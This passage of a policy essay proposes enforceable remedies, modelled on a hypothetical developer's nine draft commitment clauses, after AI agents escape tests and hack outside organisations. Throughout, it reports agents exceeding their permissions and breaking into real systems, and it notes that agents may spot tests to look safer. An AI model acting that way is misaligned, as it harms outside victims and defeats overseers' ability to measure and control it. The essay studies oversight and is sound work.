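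Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Article 93 procedure closely resembles the commitments procedure in EU competition law. However, Article 93 does not require the Commission to let outsiders comment on the offered commitments.

The maximum fine under the Act's rules for these models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

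It is less clear that the Commission could impose this fine simply because a provider broke its commitments. Article 101 of the Act lists ignoring a measure the Commission has requested as a ground for a fine, but does not expressly mention binding commitments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. A breach might therefore lead to new proceedings before a fine, so the commitments should have some consequences of their own.

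As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made any provider's commitments binding under Article 93. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

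These incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models during testing. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duties run from the start of the model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as placing them on the market. Commitments could reduce the uncertainty by expressly covering tests, but a developer that believes the Act does not apply to its tests has less reason to offer any.

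### State laws and OpenAI's undertakings

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework, which only the state attorney general can seek. A developer that wrote a numerical target and a date into its framework would therefore take on something like a duty of result. But the developer writes the framework itself, just as Facebook wrote the assertions that PwC assessed, and it has good reason to leave out such a target.

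Legislators cut the maximum penalty in California's SB 53 from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

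New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (New York Law Journal, 2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will have the power to make rules. That power may matter more than the fines, because the office could require developers to report comparable figures. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach, but an attorney general who sued under either could still negotiate a progress-reporting remedy in a settlement.

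OpenAI made more specific commitments in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its conversion into a more conventional company. The non-profit that controls OpenAI keeps a safety committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not its shareholders' financial interests.

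These terms specify who can stop a release but include no measure of whether OpenAI's models are becoming safer. The committee also has to hear about a danger before it can act. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack.

### The White House accord

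In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review progress reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House did not announce a way to enforce it.

The companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, and until 31 January 2027 to put the controls and review committees in place. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has announced what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

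The accord has deadlines, checkers and reports, but no legal sanction. The deadlines are for creating teams and committees, not for making a model behave better. A company could meet all of them while its agents kept breaking into other people's systems. The accord may still help a later regulator, since a company that already has an outside evaluator and written controls could measure a baseline sooner.

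### Cruise's crash reports and OpenAI's pause

The closest American precedent for a remedy after a safety failure comes from driverless cars. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

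Under a consent order in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to submit a plan for better crash reporting. For two years, or three if NHTSA chose, it also had to report how many vehicles it was running and how far they had travelled. Those figures would have let NHTSA calculate a crash rate. A fleet that has four crashes in one quarter and two in the next has not improved its crash rate if it also drove half as far.

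The order focused on honest reporting and did not require Cruise to reach a particular crash rate. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there was little time to see whether the order worked.

OpenAI provides a precedent for the technical side of such a remedy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

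OpenAI adopted these measures voluntarily, described them itself, and could drop them. Its account still makes it harder for other developers to argue that a pause of several days or a fast halt system is impossible.

### An agent that attacks outsiders during a test

Suppose a developer called Calder tests an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network. Someone has left an internet connection open, and the agent uses it to break into two real companies and change their files. Calder reports this to the Commission, which opens a structured dialogue.

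The example resembles the UK AI Security Institute's exercise with Mythos 5 and several other real cases. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, partly by guessing login details that it believed the test allowed it to use.

Calder has two faults to fix. Its test system had a gap that let the agent out, and the agent exceeded its permissions by using it. Calder can close the gap quickly because it controls its own network. It may not know how to make the agent reliably stay within its permissions, so that fix needs time and a way to measure progress.

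The nine clauses below are a draft of what Calder might offer, with illustrative numbers. A "crossing" is any attempt by the agent to enter, change or deceive an outside system or person without permission. An attempt counts even if it fails or the agent believes its target is simulated.

> **Clause 1 (scope)** These duties cover every Calder model, released or not, that can act on computer systems, and every later model that does similar work. They apply during training, testing and use.

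Without the second half of that first sentence, Calder could retire the model and start again. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned Soares that providers can do the same under the AI Act by saying they have shut down one model and are using another. The clause covers unreleased models because the harm happened before release.

> **Clause 2 (baseline)** Within 30 days, Calder will give the model involved in the incident 1,000 different tasks in sealed copies of real systems, each with an apparent way out, and report the number of crossings. The checker will write half the tasks. Calder will keep this model available until the remedy ends.

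This clause fills the main gap in DeepSeek's commitments. The deadline is short because Calder will want to start repairing the model, and the first measurement must cover the version that caused the harm. Every task gives the model a chance to escape, because a model without one will look safe. Suppose the agent escapes in 200 of the 1,000 tasks, or 20%, close to the rate in the British exercise.

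> **Clause 3 (target)** By day 180 the model must make at most 12 crossings in 1,000 new tasks and complete at least 90% as much permitted work as it did at baseline. Later models must meet the same limits before Calder releases them or connects them to outside systems. The parties may change these figures once, before day 60.

A result of 12 in 1,000 would make the Commission 95% confident that the true rate on such tasks was below 2%. The second figure prevents Calder from passing with an agent that refuses every security task. Hearth could have lowered its rate of invented cases in the same way.

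The option to revise the figures after some testing comes from Meta's housing settlement. But here the original figures would stand if the talks failed, so Calder could not escape a target by refusing to negotiate.

> Under clause 4, Calder will report on days 90, 180, 270 and 360, and before each release of a covered model. Each report will include the number of tasks and crossings, and how often the model appeared to recognise a test. Calder will report any real crossing within 72 hours of learning of it.

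Calendar dates alone would suit a company that replaced its models once a year, but Calder might release three models between two reports. The figure for test recognition matters because fewer crossings could mean that the agent behaves better or only that it has become better at spotting tests.

The 72-hour limit comes from New York. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report the AI Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for programmers. That failure supports a separate duty to report incidents. The Commission should also send a formal information request for each report. Wilson Sonsini warns providers that inaccurate answers to such requests can themselves lead to fines.

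> **Clause 5. Checker.** The Commission will appoint the checker and Calder will pay. The checker will have the same access as Calder's own safety staff and may write and run its own tests. Calder will not record those tests or train any model on them.

The clause follows the example of Microsoft's Technical Committee, and the Commission's rules already allow this kind of access. When evaluating a model, the Commission can ask for everything the provider's employees can see, including the source code and the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, so that the test questions stay secret.

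> **Clause 6, publication.** Within 14 days of each report, the Commission will publish the figures and the checker's conclusions. Calder may ask the Commission to withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a business secret, but not the number of tasks, the number of crossings or a missed target.

Meta's housing settlement had no such clause, and its public results stopped early. Calder also cannot veto the checker's conclusions, whereas Anthropic could in METR's review.

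> **Clause 7 (Cure).** If Calder misses the target and accurately reports the miss, it has 45 days to meet the target. It may use this cure period only once. No cure period applies to a false or incomplete report.

Suppose Calder's model makes 15 crossings on day 180. The measured rate is 1.5%, but the Commission can't yet rule out a true rate above 2%, so Calder has missed the target. Calder reports the miss and improves the model, which makes 9 crossings on new tasks on day 220. Calder pays no fine. The eight months that Meta's housing settlement allowed before a formal dispute would be far too long for an agent that may be attacking people.

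The Cruise case shows why false reports need separate treatment. The company's penalty was for leaving information out of its reports, not for the crash. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

> Clause 8, automatic limits. From the first day, Calder will test covered models' hacking skills only on systems without internet access, and will be able to halt every test within 60 seconds. If it misses the target after the cure period, or a report is more than 14 days late, covered models will lose access to outside systems, including in customers' products. Access will return when the checker confirms that the models meet the target.

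The first sentence gives Calder a specific duty that an inspector could check in an afternoon. It also protects outsiders while the agent is still unreliable, since even a model that met the target might attack in 12 of every 1,000 opportunities. Pandit suggested a similar restriction on internet access until a provider had dealt with its safety problems.

The other limits take effect without a new decision. Calder would have agreed to them in advance, which should prevent a dispute like the one over Meta's privacy order. The penalty is also narrower than a recall, because customers would lose only the functions that let a model act elsewhere. They could still use Calder's models to write and answer questions.

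> Under clause 9 (exit), the duties end after two consecutive reports meet the target with no real crossing between them, but not before day 360. If Calder withdraws its agents, the reports stop, but it must give 60 days' notice before it tests or releases similar agents.

This clause ends the reporting based on results, whereas Meta's settlement set a fixed date. It also keeps a duty to give notice, which Google no longer had after the CMA released it from its commitments. The 360-day minimum gives the checker time to examine at least one replacement model.

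An American version would need few changes. A judge could decide from the clauses whether Calder had made 12 crossings or 13, so they should satisfy the specificity rule under which the FTC lost the LabMD case.

### Secrecy and candour

Calder could reasonably object that the checker's access is dangerous, because anyone who stole the weights could run a copy of the agent without safeguards. The Commission must consider an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them, but every additional person with access still adds some risk. The checker could reduce that risk by working only on Calder's premises. Martino Lena writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

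Publishing the figures is much less risky than describing how an agent got out, which might help an attacker. Knowing that an agent made 200 crossings in 1,000 tasks gives an attacker almost no help. *California SB 53* is more cautious and exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. That protects sensitive details, but it also means outsiders can't use the reports to tell whether a particular developer's incidents are becoming rarer.

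A harder objection is that Calder faces a year of supervision because it reported the break-ins, while a more secretive competitor avoids it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed similar incidents in 2026, and regulators would know much less if they had not.

The clauses partly meet this objection. If Calder reports a real crossing on time, it exits later but is not fined, and if it accurately reports a missed target, it gets more time. The Commission could go further by asking Calder's competitors to run the same 1,000 tasks. If they had to publish the results, they would gain less by staying silent. But disclosing an incident would still lead to supervision, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be worse than the supervision.

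### Skill and research

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, and adds that few outside experts can evaluate frontier models. Independence rules may shrink that group further. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know these models best have probably worked with a provider.

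An agency without enough skill may end up accepting the company's own idea of success. Martino Lena warns that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

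This is a good reason to keep each remedy narrow. The Commission needs a definition of a crossing, 1,000 suitable tasks and people who can recognise a crossing in the records, but it does not need to decide whether Calder's models are safe in general. It could test a proposed checker by hiding known crossings among harmless records, as with the planted errors in Hearth's case. If no checker did well, the Commission would be wiser to keep the agent offline than to rely on a report nobody could check.

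Calder's target is fixed, but it leaves room for the research that some critics fear fixed targets would freeze. Calder can retrain the agent, add a second model that blocks forbidden actions or try something new. It can also study an agent that attacks constantly, as long as the agent stays on a sealed system. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument is persuasive against rules that dictate a method, but Calder's target doesn't dictate one.

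The target could still lead Calder's engineers to concentrate on the kinds of task in the test and neglect other ways an agent can harm people. The duty to report real crossings is a partial check, because an agent that passed the tests and then attacked someone would show that the tests had missed something. The Commission should then be able to give Calder notice and replace the tasks without reopening the whole remedy.

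### When a stop order should come first

Under the remedy, outsiders bear some risk while Calder improves. Suppose a developer's tests have a 1% chance each week of seriously harming someone. Over the 26 weeks before the target takes effect, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 23%. That might be tolerable if the harm were a few hours of lost work on a website that has backups, but it would be unacceptable if a hospital could lose its records or a model could give someone working instructions for a biological weapon.

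The Commission should therefore stop the dangerous activity first if a single repetition could cause grave or irreversible harm. It should do the same if the developer cannot explain how the failure happened, cannot halt the model quickly or has lied about the incident, because the Commission would then have little reason to trust a plan to improve. If the worst plausible result is limited and the developer can contain it, an order to stop everything the model does would usually harm users more than it protected them.

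The Commission can act quickly under its July 2026 rules, which let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

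Taking Calder's model off the market would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened in Calder's own tests. A stop order has to name the activity that causes the danger, in this case testing with an internet connection. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the Commission might be unable to order Calder to stop such testing, and would have to rely on Calder's agreement or on national laws against hacking. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

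The same tests can be used to decide when a stopped activity may resume. As under Rite Aid's settlement, testing would come before use, so Calder could reconnect its agent only after the checker had counted no more than 12 crossings in 1,000 new tasks. A limit of 12 would be far too high for a failure that could kill many people. In that case, the developer would need a safety case that the checker had tried to refute, and the activity should stay stopped if the checker could not judge the safety case.
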